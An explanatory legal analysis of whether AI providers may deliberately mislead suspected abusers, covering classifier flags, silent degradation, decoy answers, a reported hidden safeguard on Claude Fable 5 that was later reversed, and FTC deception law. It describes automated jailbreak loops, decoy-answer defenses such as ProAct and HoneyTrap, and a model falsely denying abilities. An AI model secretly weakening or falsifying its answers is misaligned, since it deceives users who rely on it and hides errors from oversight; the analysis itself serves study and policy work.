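# Legal accountability when AI providers deliberately mislead suspected abusers

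## What does it mean for an AI provider to mislead a suspected abuser?

An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model and runs it for users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Providers forbid some uses of their models, such as writing malicious software or designing dangerous viruses, and they run automatic checks to catch people who try. When a check flags a request, the provider can refuse it. It can also mislead the user by secretly giving an answer that is false or deliberately worse than it could be. That user may be a criminal, or someone whose ordinary question triggered the check.

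Most of the relevant law is older than AI, so lawyers asking whether a provider may mislead a suspected abuser have to argue largely by analogy from rules about advertising, dangerous products and police stings. How well an analogy holds depends on exactly what the provider did and what the user believed as a result.

### From a request to a flag

A programmer at a small medical clinic might ask an AI model to check the code of the appointment-booking software she wrote for security weaknesses so that she can fix them. Her request is legitimate, but a thief with a stolen copy of the code could send the same request word for word, and the provider may have little other evidence to tell the two apart.

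A classifier screens the request. This is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that only sorts content into categories. It typically produces a score for how strongly the request resembles the kind the provider wants to stop. The provider sets a threshold and treats anything that scores above it as suspected abuse. If the programmer's request scores above the threshold, she becomes a flagged user.

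Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on the company's current models cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that a user never typed can set them off. A first alarm does not always decide the outcome. Anthropic has described a two-stage design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier.

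An account can also come under suspicion. After a lot of recent activity that its systems consider risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account, whatever the subject. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also warns businesses that if they don't give each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation, including people who sent nothing suspicious, may temporarily lose access when suspicious activity crosses a threshold.

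A false positive flags a request that the provider never meant to stop, such as the programmer's, while a false negative lets the thief get his help. For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and providers choose the balance deliberately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. Its examples of ambiguous requests include hunting for weaknesses in code, which the classifiers block because attackers do it as well as defenders, so the programmer has a good chance of being flagged.

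A better classifier can reduce false positives without letting through many more harmful requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. In its tests, biology requests then went to a weaker model about 85% less often, and the classifier still generally caught the harmful ones. Some false positives remain, and Anthropic expects that there will always be some.

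So a flag is a suspicion based on a number. OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

### One request, four responses

Suppose the clinic's software has several trivial flaws and a serious one that lets strangers read patients' records, and that the model could find them all.

The provider could refuse. The programmer would then know that she will get no help from it, and she could hire a human reviewer, contest the block or try a competitor. She may also learn the reason. According to the revised text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a blocked request sent through the company's programming interface returns the category of refusal.

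With a visible fallback, the provider passes the request to a weaker model and tells her so. In Anthropic's apps, she would see a notice of the switch, and the answer would carry the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model might well miss the serious flaw, but because she knows which model did the review, she can treat a clean result with due suspicion.

Silent degradation means the provider deliberately makes an answer less useful without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic adopted it for one narrow class of requests to Fable 5 and announced within days that it would stop. In the clinic's case, the model the programmer chose appears to answer as usual, but it lists only the trivial flaws and describes each one correctly. Every sentence may be true, but she falsely believes that a strong model used its full ability and found nothing worse. She therefore fixes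 the trivial flaws and leaves the patients' records exposed.

A policy notice is a general public statement that the provider answers some requests differently. It would not help a user much, because she could read it and still not know whether it applied to her. To find out, she would need an individual notice about the particular answer or her account.

The last possibility is a decoy answer, which the provider knows or intends to be false and presents as real help. For example, the model reports a serious flaw in a sound part of a program and supplies a repair that fixes nothing. The user installs it and stops looking for flaws, which leaves her worse off than if the model had refused.

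Decoys have a long history in computer security. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting models that anyone can download, traces the practice from the fabricated documents that Clifford Stoll used against an intruder, through honeypots (fake systems that exist to attract attackers), to decoy files. Researchers are now applying the idea to chatbots. *HoneyTrap* (2026) proposes a system instructed to help when a query looks benign and to mislead when it looks malicious, in order to waste the attacker's time and resources.

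The honeypot is a weaker precedent than it looks. Ordinary customers have no reason to open a honeypot, so opening one is already grounds for suspicion. HoneyTrap would give misleading answers through the same interface as honest ones, and only the system's assessment of the user would determine which they get. The clinic's programmer could therefore be misled without having done anything wrong. The design in *Fool's Gold* has this problem less often, because its false content appears only after someone has removed the model's refusals, which people don't do by accident.

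### False on purpose, or just wrong

Language models also produce fluent, confident falsehoods that nobody intended, usually called hallucinations. If the programmer reads in the model's output that her software has no serious flaws, that statement could be a hallucination or a decoy, and the two would look identical on her screen.

Proof of a deliberate falsehood allows legal claims that a mere error does not. A fraud claim generally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or had no regard for whether it was true. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, which it can do and still run a model that sometimes errs. Under some consumer-protection rules, however, a statement need only be likely to mislead, whatever anyone intended, so an honest mistake is not always a defence.

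Researchers disagree about whether deception by an AI model requires intent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to models. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with intent both to mislead and to achieve an objective. This disagreement mostly stops mattering when a provider orders the falsehood, because people at the company decided that flagged users should get false answers and put that decision into an instruction, a setting or a set of training examples. A court looking for intent could examine those people and their documents without deciding whether the model had intentions.

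Silent degradation is harder to classify because it may involve no false statement. A rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), written for grading model answers in experiments, treats withholding as deceptive only where the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. The rubric has no legal force, but its test is a sensible one to apply here. A provider that hides the degradation wants the user to keep believing she has the normal product, because the hiding works only while she believes it.

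Some cases fall in between. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* reports that an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, would agree that it could draw a cat out of text characters, then deny that it could draw at all when the subject was a bomb. The model made this switch in about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects that the researchers tried. The false denials misled whoever read them, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone at Anthropic had asked for them, so they look more like a defect than a fraud.

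A provider can deliberately reduce a model's performance for flagged users, and the weakened model may then invent something false. The provider's decision made such an error more likely, even though nobody chose that particular falsehood. It is unclear how a court would classify it.

Outsiders would struggle to tell any of these cases apart. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a provider can train a model to be honest and still make it less honest at runtime whenever a classifier is triggered, perhaps for only a tiny fraction of users. The provider's published description of the training would still be accurate. Any proof would be in the provider's own records.

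### The case for hiding it, and the cost

When an AI provider visibly blocks a request, an abuser can see that it failed and keep altering it until the notice stops appearing. If the provider instead returns an answer that is slightly worse than it should be, he has much less information to guide his changes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post that is mostly critical of Anthropic's hidden safeguard, accepts this as the most likely reason for hiding it.

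*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's apology and its explanation for making the safeguards invisible. Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time, while invisible ones can target a narrower set of requests and catch very few innocent people. The second claim matters because it appeals to the interests of innocent users, fewer of whom would get a worse answer if the safeguard were hidden. It is also consistent with the revised System Card that followed, where Anthropic wrote that it had put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first and would work on their precision after launch.

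Innocent people who do get caught can't find out, so they can't report the mistake as a programmer who sees a notice can. Anthropic says that reports of wrong blocks help it narrow its safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that without such reports the provider loses much of its reason to fix mistakes, and that the safeguard could grow in scope without anyone outside noticing. People whom no classifier ever flagged are left unsure too. The post describes AI safety researchers who were reluctant to use the model at all because they could not tell whether their work would set off the safeguard.

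It's unclear how much the secrecy improves security. One commenter under the post argued that a capable state would soon learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals, so that only ordinary people would stay fooled. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare the answers with. More awkwardly for Anthropic, the post raises the question of why the company used visible safeguards for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem the graver dangers, if hidden ones work so much better. Providers also have other ways to discourage repeated attempts. Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks. Neither the company's statement nor the post includes an estimate of how much abuse concealment would prevent, and any legal test that weighs benefit against harm would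 need one.

### Three kinds of proceeding

A misleading answer could end up before a judge in quite different ways.

A regulator can act against the provider on the public's behalf. In the United States, this would most likely be the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. A regulator usually seeks an order that makes the company stop, and sometimes money. It can also demand internal documents before it brings a case, which is important when victims don't know they were deceived.

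The programmer could instead bring a private claim for money. She would first have to suspect something, then prove what the provider did and what she lost as a result. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026) is a current suit of this kind on a different subject. It is a proposed class action, in which one customer asks to sue on behalf of many. Karl Kahn alleges that Anthropic's $100 and $200 monthly plans deliver far less use than the advertised "5x" and "20x", and he wants refunds for subscribers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage*. Anthropic replied that its terms clearly referred to use per session and would not have misled a reasonable consumer, Mealey's (2026) reported.

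By mid-November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California had narrowed what appears to be the same case and let the rest proceed, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The allegations have not been proved, because at that stage a judge decides only whether they could support a claim if true.

Other customers have sued over reduced service. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* reports that two users of Perplexity, an AI search company, allege that it cut what subscribers could do partway through their terms without notice. Another proposed class action against Anthropic, described in the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), concerns a period when technical faults weakened Claude's coding tool. That complaint is partly about answers that became worse by accident, which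 shows that customers may sue over those too.

In a criminal trial, the state prosecutes the user, and the provider is not on trial. The user might raise entrapment, a defence that applies when the state induced a crime the accused was not already disposed to commit. If the defence succeeds, the user is not convicted but receives no compensation. Because the defence concerns the state's conduct, a provider's deception would normally matter only if the provider was acting as a state agent, a private party whose conduct the law attributes to the government. The defence does not help the clinic's programmer, who has not been charged with a crime.

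As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether an AI provider may deliberately mislead a flagged user, though an unpublished order could exist. The closest known decision, about Claude's usage advertising, concerns what Anthropic told all its customers about their plans.

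## Have providers actually done this?

Anthropic has almost certainly misled suspected abusers deliberately. For two or three days at most in June 2026, it appears to have weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the users (silent degradation), because their requests looked like work on advanced AI models. There is no evidence that Anthropic gave anyone a decoy answer. The closest things to decoys are a setting in some leaked code, a trap for web scrapers and several laboratory experiments.

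### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it has extra safeguards. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), listed safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). When a request triggered a safeguard, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time.

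The post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described only in section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities. It applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were building systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure to train across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* preserves the original in full, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the same wording.

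Anthropic named three ways of limiting the model. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. With parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the provider retrains only a small part of the model or trains a small add-on. In each case the user would still get an answer from Fable 5 under its own name, but it would be worse than the model could have given, and Anthropic didn't explain how much worse.

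It estimated that the safeguard, which users would not notice, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If "traffic" means requests, that is three in every ten thousand.

The 0.03% average doesn't show how often the affected organisations might have received weakened answers. Suppose that 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, and that all the weakened answers went to them. Then about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. Companies that train AI models probably send far more than an average share of requests, which would lower that percentage, perhaps by a lot. Even so, a customer in the affected group could have received weakened answers much more often than 0.03% of the time. The figure also isn't an error rate, because Anthropic didn't estimate how many of the affected requests would come from people who were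 doing nothing it forbids.

The card gave two reasons for the restriction. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also said that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". These are reasons to withhold help, but they don't explain why the user shouldn't know about it. Anthropic addressed that question only when it gave up the secrecy.

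### The backlash and the reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected some of the responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models and writes Interconnects, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried.

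Howard's and Behnam Neyshabur's complaints would apply equally to a visible restriction. Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the company was holding back science by concentrating these abilities within itself. Lambert was also angry about the concealment. He called a model that quietly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The concealment is the only part that raises a question of deception, and the only part that Anthropic changed.

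Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity requests already did. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

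Anthropic's reason for the secrecy is that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and quicker to build because it doesn't have to withstand probing. This is a reasonable engineering argument. When people find ways around a visible safeguard, the provider can widen it, but then it catches more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard needs less widening, at least until someone works out where its boundary is.

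Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. A commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported what looks like one: they were moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. They said Opus 4.8's work was good enough that they wouldn't have detected the switch without the notice. This is one person's experience, but it fits Anthropic's prediction and shows why users wanted the notice.

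The visible system also caused problems for people who test models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. But they knew this was happening. Anthropic could also report that in 20.9% of its trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 completed the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that test and the unrestricted Mythos 5 scored 88%. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester who triggered it would have seen a lower score without knowing why.

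Anthropic gave another reason for the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quoted a spokesperson who said the safeguards protected the lead that the United States and its allies hold in advanced chips and the software that runs them. The spokesperson gave the example of stopping Claude from improving chips that foreign adversaries had developed.

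Some press accounts confuse the details. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, but according to the original card, the distillation safeguard was visible. The difference affects who might have been misled. Distillation typically involves collecting a model's answers at scale, while the hidden safeguard was triggered by the subject of a request, so an engineer with a single question about training infrastructure could have set it off. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, which is how its replacement works, but the original card expressly ruled that out for the first version.

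### Did the hidden limits ever run?

Two accounts suggest that Anthropic withdrew the safeguard before switching it on, in which case it misled nobody with a weakened answer. Understanding AI wrote that Anthropic "was planning" to degrade the responses, and The Decoder wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that the company "had planned" to do so.

Anthropic's own documents suggest that the safeguards were active. In the revised system card's section on whether the safeguards might have harmed the model itself, Anthropic refers to "the version of these safeguards we launched" and says it has now replaced that version, which changed Claude's capabilities while it was running. According to the card's list of changes for 11 June, Anthropic updated both the behaviour of the safeguards and their description. Anthropic was describing its own system to correct the record, so its account is better evidence than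 a journalist's choice of tense.

The hidden limits most likely ran from the launch on 9 June until 10 or 11 June. They can't have affected the public for much longer, because Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with a US government export-control directive.

No one has published a count of the weakened answers from that time, and no example is known, as one would expect if the concealment worked. Anthropic may still have the records. It said in its launch post that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases. The Decoder reported a longer limit of up to two years if the company flags a policy violation. If a request that triggered the hidden safeguard counted as a violation, the prompt and the weakened answer could survive into 2028. Otherwise, Anthropic had probably deleted them by mid-July, before most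 customers would have considered consulting a lawyer.

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" in the model and what looked to Anthropic like distress, according to the same section of the card. The company then tracked signs of distress and found that the launched version did not increase them, but it didn't report whether the reasoning failures had stopped. Some of the weakened answers could therefore have contained mistakes as well as omissions.

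Anthropic wrote only that it was limiting the model's effectiveness, and nothing it published suggests that it wanted Claude to say things it knew to be untrue. The example of a model slipping a subtle bug into a researcher's code is a hypothetical from *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The word "sabotage" came from critics. On the evidence so far, Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph on page 13 of the system card, then degraded answers without telling any individual user. Whether that disclosure was adequate is a question for consumer law.

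### Decoys in leaked code and on the web

Goldman also recalled developers complaining earlier in 2026 that quiet changes had made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, worse. Those changes were an ordinary product update, and there is no suggestion that Anthropic was singling out suspected abusers. A different discovery about Claude Code comes closer to a decoy.

On 30 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a file that let anyone reconstruct the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an intern at a blockchain company found the file and posted more than 512,000 lines of code online, and Anthropic confirmed the leak. Nolan (2026) reported it the next day in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

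Developers who read the code found a setting labelled as protection against distillation, with the value "fake_tools". A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that opens a file, and the model works from a written definition of each tool. The developers inferred that Anthropic's servers could add definitions of tools that don't exist. A competitor who recorded Claude Code's traffic to train a copy would then teach the copy to call imaginary tools.

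The leaked code shows that the setting existed, but not what the servers did with it, because the server code was not in the leak. The setting was off by default, although Anthropic could turn it on remotely. According to one analysis, the servers probably did not simply add fake tools to the real ones, because if Claude had tried to use a fake tool, the customer would have seen an error message.

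Even if the developers were right about the purpose, the fake tools would sit in the background material that the model reads, and the customer's question would still receive a real reply, so they would not be decoy answers in the sense used here. As far as the code shows, the setting also didn't depend on suspicion of a particular user. It would have planted the same false material in the traffic of honest customers, who would normally never see it, to spoil the records of anyone copying that traffic.

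Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, took a gentler approach with AI Labyrinth in 2025. When the system detects a bot copying a site without permission, it leads the bot into a maze of irrelevant AI-generated pages to waste its time. Cloudflare said it tried to keep false information out of those pages. It deceives the bot's owner about whether the pages belong to the real site, but anyone who reads them should not come to believe anything false about the subjects they cover. An AI provider would find this harder to do, because a user who asks how to repair a piece of software needs a relevant answer, and a convincing decoy would have to be wrong about the repair itself.

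### Decoy answers in experiments

Researchers have built systems that give decoy answers. Most target jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals. Attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks with software that sends a prompt, uses a second model to judge whether the reply is harmful enough to count as a success, and revises the prompt if it isn't. An honest refusal helps this process because the software can detect that the prompt failed and try again.

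*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, a system meant to make jailbreaking software stop early. When the model refuses a request, a second AI system writes a fake answer that looks like forbidden help but contains nothing useful. It works from a short summary of the request, which reduces the risk that it will produce something dangerous by accident. Some of the fakes are strings of code or Morse that appear to conceal instructions. A third system judges whether the fake looks harmful and sends it back for improvement until it does or the attempts run out. The user receives the fake instead of the refusal.

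The researchers tested ProAct on six models with four automated attacks and four collections of harmful requests. In the best case, an attack's success rate fell from 94% to zero. The average reduction ranged from 61 percentage points on one small open model to 11 on GPT-5-mini, which had already resisted many of the attacks. The strongest attack, X-Teaming, spreads its attempts over a whole conversation. It still succeeded 52–78% of the time against that same small open model, down from 97–100%.

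ProAct worked better when combined with a conventional output filter. On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter alone limited X-Teaming's success rate to between 8% and 26%, and adding the decoys cut it to 2% or less. But GPT-4.1-mini was also the attacker, the judge of success and apparently the writer of the decoys. A decoy that fools a judge built on the same model may not fool a better model, let alone a person who decodes the Morse code.

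Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct does not reduce the model's usefulness, because it acts only when the model has already refused. That reasoning doesn't cover users whose innocent requests the model refuses by mistake. The clinic's programmer, for example, would get a response that only looked helpful instead of a refusal she could recognize. The researchers measured usefulness with IFEval, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions, which gives a model little reason to refuse. The test could therefore show no loss of usefulness even if every wrongly refused user received a decoy.

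*HoneyTrap* comes closer to testing the effect on innocent people. Its four cooperating AI agents mislead an attacker over a long conversation, and the evaluation paired harmful dialogues with harmless ones. Attacks succeeded much less often on all four models tested, which included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and attackers needed more effort. The paper reports that the quality of the harmless conversations held up. This is encouraging, though those models are now old, and conversation quality doesn't measure how many honest users a provider would mislead in a million conversations.

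A decoy can also test whether a suspicion is correct. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes using bait during a conversation to confirm whether the user is attempting a jailbreak before the system acts. In principle, this could spare some innocent users because the system would gather more evidence before treating them as attackers, but it would also mean baiting people who might have done nothing wrong.

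How well these defences work depends on whether the attacker can check the answers. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) treats the attacker's judge as the weak point and derives limits on an attack's success from several quantities, including how often decoys fool the judge and how many answers the attacker can verify. As an invented example, suppose the judge marks 100 answers as successes and 95 are decoys. An attacker who can check only ten, chosen at random, has about a 58% chance of finding nothing real. One who can check all 100 will find the five genuine answers, and the decoys will only have delayed him. An innocent user has no reason to expect decoys, so she may not check at all.

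Checking with the same model may not help her either. *Fool's Gold* tested models that give false answers once someone has stripped out their refusals. One attack asked for the same information repeatedly and kept the details on which the answers agreed. Of the 15 assembled answers the attack accepted on a model with 14 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), ten had a critical detail wrong. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the false answers failed to deceive the attacker, who reconstructed correct procedures.

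The researchers also had a defended model check its own answers. It flagged true and false details alike, and its corrections made true details wrong nearly as often as they fixed false ones. If a provider's decoys behaved the same way, a wrongly suspected user who asked the model to double-check its answer could get a worse one.

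## Is it a deceptive practice under United States consumer law?

A decoy answer sent to a paying customer would very probably be a deceptive practice under Section 5. Silent degradation is probably deceptive too if the provider has led users to expect either its full product or a warning, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, though the provider has better arguments than it would for a decoy. A good reason for hiding a safeguard is no defence to a deception claim and matters mainly under the separate test for unfairness. These conclusions are inferences from cases about fuel cards, phones and internet connections.

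### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*. A company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or how they use it.

The letter describes how the FTC enforces the law, and courts apply much the same test. In January 2026 a federal appeals court applied that test against Corpay, which sells fuel cards to businesses. Corpay promised five cents off each gallon with one card, but the discount averaged a tenth of a cent. Judge Rosenbaum (2026) wrote in *Federal Trade Commission versus Corpay, Inc* that the FTC did not have to prove actual deception, customer complaints or any intent to mislead.

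A provider can't defend a hidden safeguard by saying it only meant to stop criminals. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, objected to much of the FTC's 2026 proposal on steered AI outputs but agreed that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception.

Intent can make the provider's position worse. If consumers understood a claim the way the seller intended, the FTC presumes their interpretation was reasonable. It also presumes that an omitted fact is material if the seller knew an ordinary consumer would need it to evaluate the product. Good intentions matter later, when a court decides whether to issue an order against the company. The judges in Corpay's case looked at how deliberate the conduct was, whether it recurred and whether the company recognised it was wrong. Anthropic's apology and quick reversal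 would help it at that stage.

### Silent degradation

A company can deceive consumers without making a false statement if it omits information that would have kept a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation from misleading them. But the FTC accepts that not every omission is deceptive, even when consumers would have benefited from the information. Whoever brings the case has to show what users believed and why.

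For Fable 5, the best evidence of deception is Anthropic's promise in the launch post to tell users about every switch to a weaker model. A customer who read that, asked about training infrastructure and saw no notice would reasonably conclude that Fable 5 had answered at full strength. Anthropic could reply that its promise covered only the three safeguards listed in the post and was true of them. That probably wouldn't be enough, because the FTC treats even a literally true statement as deceptive if it leads customers to form a reasonable but false expectation and the seller doesn't correct it.

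Anthropic was also promoting the model's strength. On launch day, its executive Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models, Goldman reported.

The FTC would have a harder time making a case against a provider that had promised less. It could still argue that selling a product implies that the product is fit for its purpose, but a model that gives a mediocre answer to one request in three thousand is arguably still fit.

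Anthropic would struggle to argue that the restriction was immaterial. The company hid it because people who could see it would change their behaviour, and a material fact is roughly one that changes how people use a product. Anthropic was thinking of abusers, but an innocent engineer who knew about the restriction would also behave differently, by checking the answer or asking another model.

Mufarrige (2026), the FTC's head of consumer protection, separated a product's primary characteristics, such as price and function, from secondary ones such as privacy, which may matter less to buyers, in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. The quality of a model's answers belongs with function, so this distinction also suggests that buyers would care about it. Mufarrige, who was giving his own views, added that drivers don't need to know how their engines work. A provider might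 say the same about its safeguards, but a driver would want to know if the manufacturer cut the engine's power on certain roads.

The provider's best argument on materiality is that the safeguard affected very few people, so most customers would have bought the product anyway. The FTC could respond by focusing on organisations that build AI models, which may have bought the product mainly for the restricted work. The FTC also accepts a higher price as evidence that buyers cared about a feature. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov complained of "premium rates for degraded output".

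### Which statement in a decoy is false?

A decoy answer is an easier case. The provider knows that the answer is false and wants the user to believe it, so both of the FTC's presumptions apply. It doesn't matter that the clinic's programmer bought her subscription long before she installed the useless repair, because the FTC wrote in 1983 that material information can affect conduct other than a purchase. Its example was a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters.

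It's less obvious which statement the FTC should call false. It could choose the answer itself, such as "this repair closes the hole". But Section 5 doesn't require intent, so if every sentence a model produced counted as the provider's own claim, ordinary hallucinations could also break the law.

A deception claim is better based on the promise implied by every answer, that the provider is genuinely trying to help. A decoy breaks that promise, though a hallucination doesn't. Silent degradation also breaks it, even if every sentence in the answer is true. The usual warning that a model can make mistakes wouldn't help the provider, because users wouldn't read it as a warning about deliberate ones.

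Providers don't make this promise explicitly, so the FTC would have to show that users infer it. Sayyed doubts that the FTC can show this for a broader promise, that a company's AI aims at the best possible output. He regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. If an implied claim isn't reasonably clear from the advertising, the FTC needs evidence such as surveys. He adds that users may expect a model to balance accuracy against safety and legality.

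He is probably right about the broad promise. The narrow promise, that the provider won't secretly spoil an answer it appears to give, should be much easier to prove, because people can expect a model to refuse dangerous requests without expecting it to pretend to comply.

Sayyed also points out that the FTC is slower to bring deception cases about cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers of such products need repeat customers. He thinks many AI services fit this description, given the constant public testing of models, though he concedes that some answers are harder to check than others. His argument is weaker for hidden safeguards, which work by keeping users from noticing that an answer is worse.

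### Rule-breakers and business customers

Suppose the classifier was right and a thief did ask for flaws in stolen code. In this test, "reasonable" describes how someone interprets what the seller tells them, not their character, so a thief who mistakes a convincing decoy for real help has interpreted it reasonably. The FTC wouldn't need to base its case on the thief, though, because the same practice is also likely to mislead the programmer.

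If a classifier never made mistakes, the provider would have a better defence. Deception must work to the consumer's detriment, and a court might refuse to count a failed theft as a detriment. The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and would be unlikely to bring this one.

The terms of service don't settle whether the practice is deceptive. A user who reads Anthropic's ban on building competing products learns that the company might refuse her request or close her account, but not that Claude might instead give her bad answers.

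Corpay charged extra on transactions by customers it classed as "high risk". This group included people with poor credit scores and anyone who worked in trucking or transport, which probably covers many buyers of fuel cards. Corpay argued that a fee wasn't a "transaction fee" unless it applied to every transaction. The court called this argument "nonsensical" and held that the company had deceived customers by advertising "no transaction fees". By analogy, an AI provider that makes a promise to everyone can't defend itself by saying that it breaks the promise only for flagged users.

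The case also shows that business customers count as consumers under Section 5. Corpay, citing Coca-Cola and FedEx, argued that its customers were sophisticated and would have expected conditions on the discounts. The argument failed because large companies made up at most 10% of its business. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FTC Summary Judgment in Case Involving Hidden Fees* describes the ruling as a reminder that the FTC will protect small businesses.

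Anthropic's position is a little different because its hidden safeguard affected a small group of organisations that probably know a great deal about AI. When a practice targets a particular group, the FTC judges it by what a reasonable member of that group would know, and AI developers are more likely than most people to read a system card. But even an expert engineer may not notice one weakened answer, because there may be nothing to compare it with, whereas a finance department can find an unexpected fee on an invoice.

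### Does a paragraph in the system card cure it?

A seller can sometimes correct a misleading impression by disclosing the truth. In Corpay's case, the court adopted an earlier ruling that a disclaimer must be "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims". It also relied on a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based. The Ninth Circuit had held that an advertisement can mislead even if it contains truthful disclosures.

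Lawyers usually call the standard "clear and conspicuous". The order against Corpay defines this as "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary customers to understand. Online, the disclosure must be "unavoidable", and Corpay can't put important terms behind a link. These rules bind only Corpay. Courts can impose tougher requirements on a company that has already broken the law, so another company doesn't automatically violate Section 5 by putting important terms behind a link.

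In its favor, Anthropic's disclosure paragraph was plain, accurate and public on launch day, and researchers soon found it. The FTC considers whether the information was available elsewhere and how familiar the public is with the product, so Anthropic could point to the press coverage.

The provider would probably still lose despite its disclosure, which was a single paragraph in a very long document. Far more customers would have read the launch post, which gave the opposite impression. In the FTC's view, fine print often fails to correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A company may also break the law if its first contact with a buyer is deceptive, even if the buyer later learns the truth.

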